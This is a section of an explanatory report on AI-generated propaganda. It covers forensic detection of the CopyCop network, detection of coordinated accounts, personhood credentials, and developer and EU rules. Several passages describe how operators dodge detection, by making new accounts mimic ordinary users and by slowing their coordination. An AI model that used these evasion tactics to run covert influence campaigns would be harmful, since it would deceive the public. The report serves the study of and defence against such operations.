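A language model searched the CopyCop articles for instructions and comments that the writing model had left behind. It found them in 238 articles (9 per cent), spread across 50 of the 84 sites (60 per cent). Someone reading a single article would most likely have noticed nothing, but would have had a good chance of finding a leak by reading the whole site. In 42 cases, the French text contained some English. In 81, mostly on a single site, the writing model had introduced itself as some kind of expert.

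The most revealing leak was a checklist in which the model marked ten instructions as followed. They included rewriting the source article in French, removing any mention of other media, condemning Macron and Zelensky, and speaking well of Putin. This is better evidence than any judgement about style because it shows the operator's purpose in their own terms.

The articles also repeated one another. Nearly 10 per cent shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 per cent of the newspaper articles. Quotations were about a third as common as in the newspaper, which fits the instruction to leave out other media. Repetition is harder to avoid than leaked notes because it shows up only when someone compares thousands of texts.

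*Propaganda Forensics* also tried to identify the model. It assumed that a language model asked to rewrite a text will change less if the text already resembles its own writing. Seven models rewrote both collections. Three models based on Llama 3, which the security company Recorded Future had already named as suspects, changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles. But so did two models from the Mistral family that nobody had suspected, and one of them showed the largest difference. The result is therefore consistent with Llama 3 but can't single it out. Part of the gap may also come from differences between propaganda and journalism rather than from who wrote the texts.

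All this work started from sites that the French government and Recorded Future had already exposed. Forensics of this kind can confirm that AI wrote the material and show what the operators wanted, but nobody here tested whether it can find an unknown network among millions of ordinary websites.

### Watching the accounts

An operation still has to push its message through many accounts at roughly the same time, however well each post reads. Platforms can look for accounts that were created in the same week, share technical infrastructure, or promote the same links together. Rewriting its articles did not hide that LKM had registered its websites within ten weeks in mid-2025, or that its fake commenters had joined X in the same period.

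Operators can imitate normal behaviour too. The Malaysian platform's software made new accounts act like ordinary users for a while before using them in campaigns, and the suspicious accounts that Two Six Technologies tracks have begun to be active at more typical human hours. AI agents could make such imitation cheaper and more convincing. But accounts have to act together to amplify anything, which leaves a pattern, and AI agents can't do much about that. An operator can weaken the pattern by being slower and less coordinated, but this also weakens the campaign.

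Real people also coordinate, though. Trade unions and fan clubs ask their members to post the same message on the same day, and many members have new or rarely used accounts. A platform that relies on behaviour alone will sometimes silence a genuine campaign, so it needs other evidence that the accounts don't belong to real people.

One way to get that evidence is to make users prove they are people. Musser mentions that AI companies could require such proof from customers, and a social network could do the same. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a digital certificate that an institution issues only once to each person. Holders can use it to show a website that they are real people without revealing their names, and cryptography prevents websites from linking a holder's accounts to each other.

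This would bring back the limit that language models removed. The Malaysian platform's thousand accounts would need a thousand people, or a thousand certificates willingly lent or rented by others. If each certificate rented for $10, the accounts would cost $10,000, about 14 times as much as ten million posts from a small model. This would not stop an organisation with real staff, such as the Chinese police operation with its 300 operators in one province, but it would limit how many citizens each operator could pretend to be.

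Requiring people to prove they are human burdens legitimate users. To issue only one certificate per person, an institution has to check people's documents or scan their bodies, and it may keep records that a government can demand or a thief can steal. A dissident might reasonably doubt a promise that nobody can connect the certificate to an anonymous account. People without identity documents might not get a certificate. Platforms could reduce the harm by making the proof optional and giving verified accounts more reach, but anonymous users would then lose some of their audience.

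### What developers and lawmakers require

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion is among the most serious risks of their models. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before releasing a model. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its usage rules, including restrictions on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

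OpenAI's choice fits the evidence that better models add little in single messages, while Google DeepMind's fits the evidence that they add more in conversation. Neither company treats cheap, competent text as a dangerous capability in itself.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires disclosure. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

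A covert operation run by a foreign intelligence service will ignore these rules. A firm like LKM has a registered business in France and other clients, so the threat of a fine could change what it is willing to sell. But the law requires firms to disclose their use of AI, so an operation could label every article as AI-written and still conceal who paid for it. In the experiments, that disclosure made far less difference to readers than learning what the chatbot had been told to do.

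Enforcement is also uneven. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) describes how false stories get around the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to deal with risks such as disinformation. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the act's transparency rules. Telegram, which the EU has not classed as a very large platform, has no system for reporting disinformation, and stories from X appear there within hours. When authorities block a sanctioned Russian channel, copies continue under slightly different names. Countries in the western Balkans that hope to join the EU don't have to apply the act, and they have few people to monitor AI-generated content in their languages.
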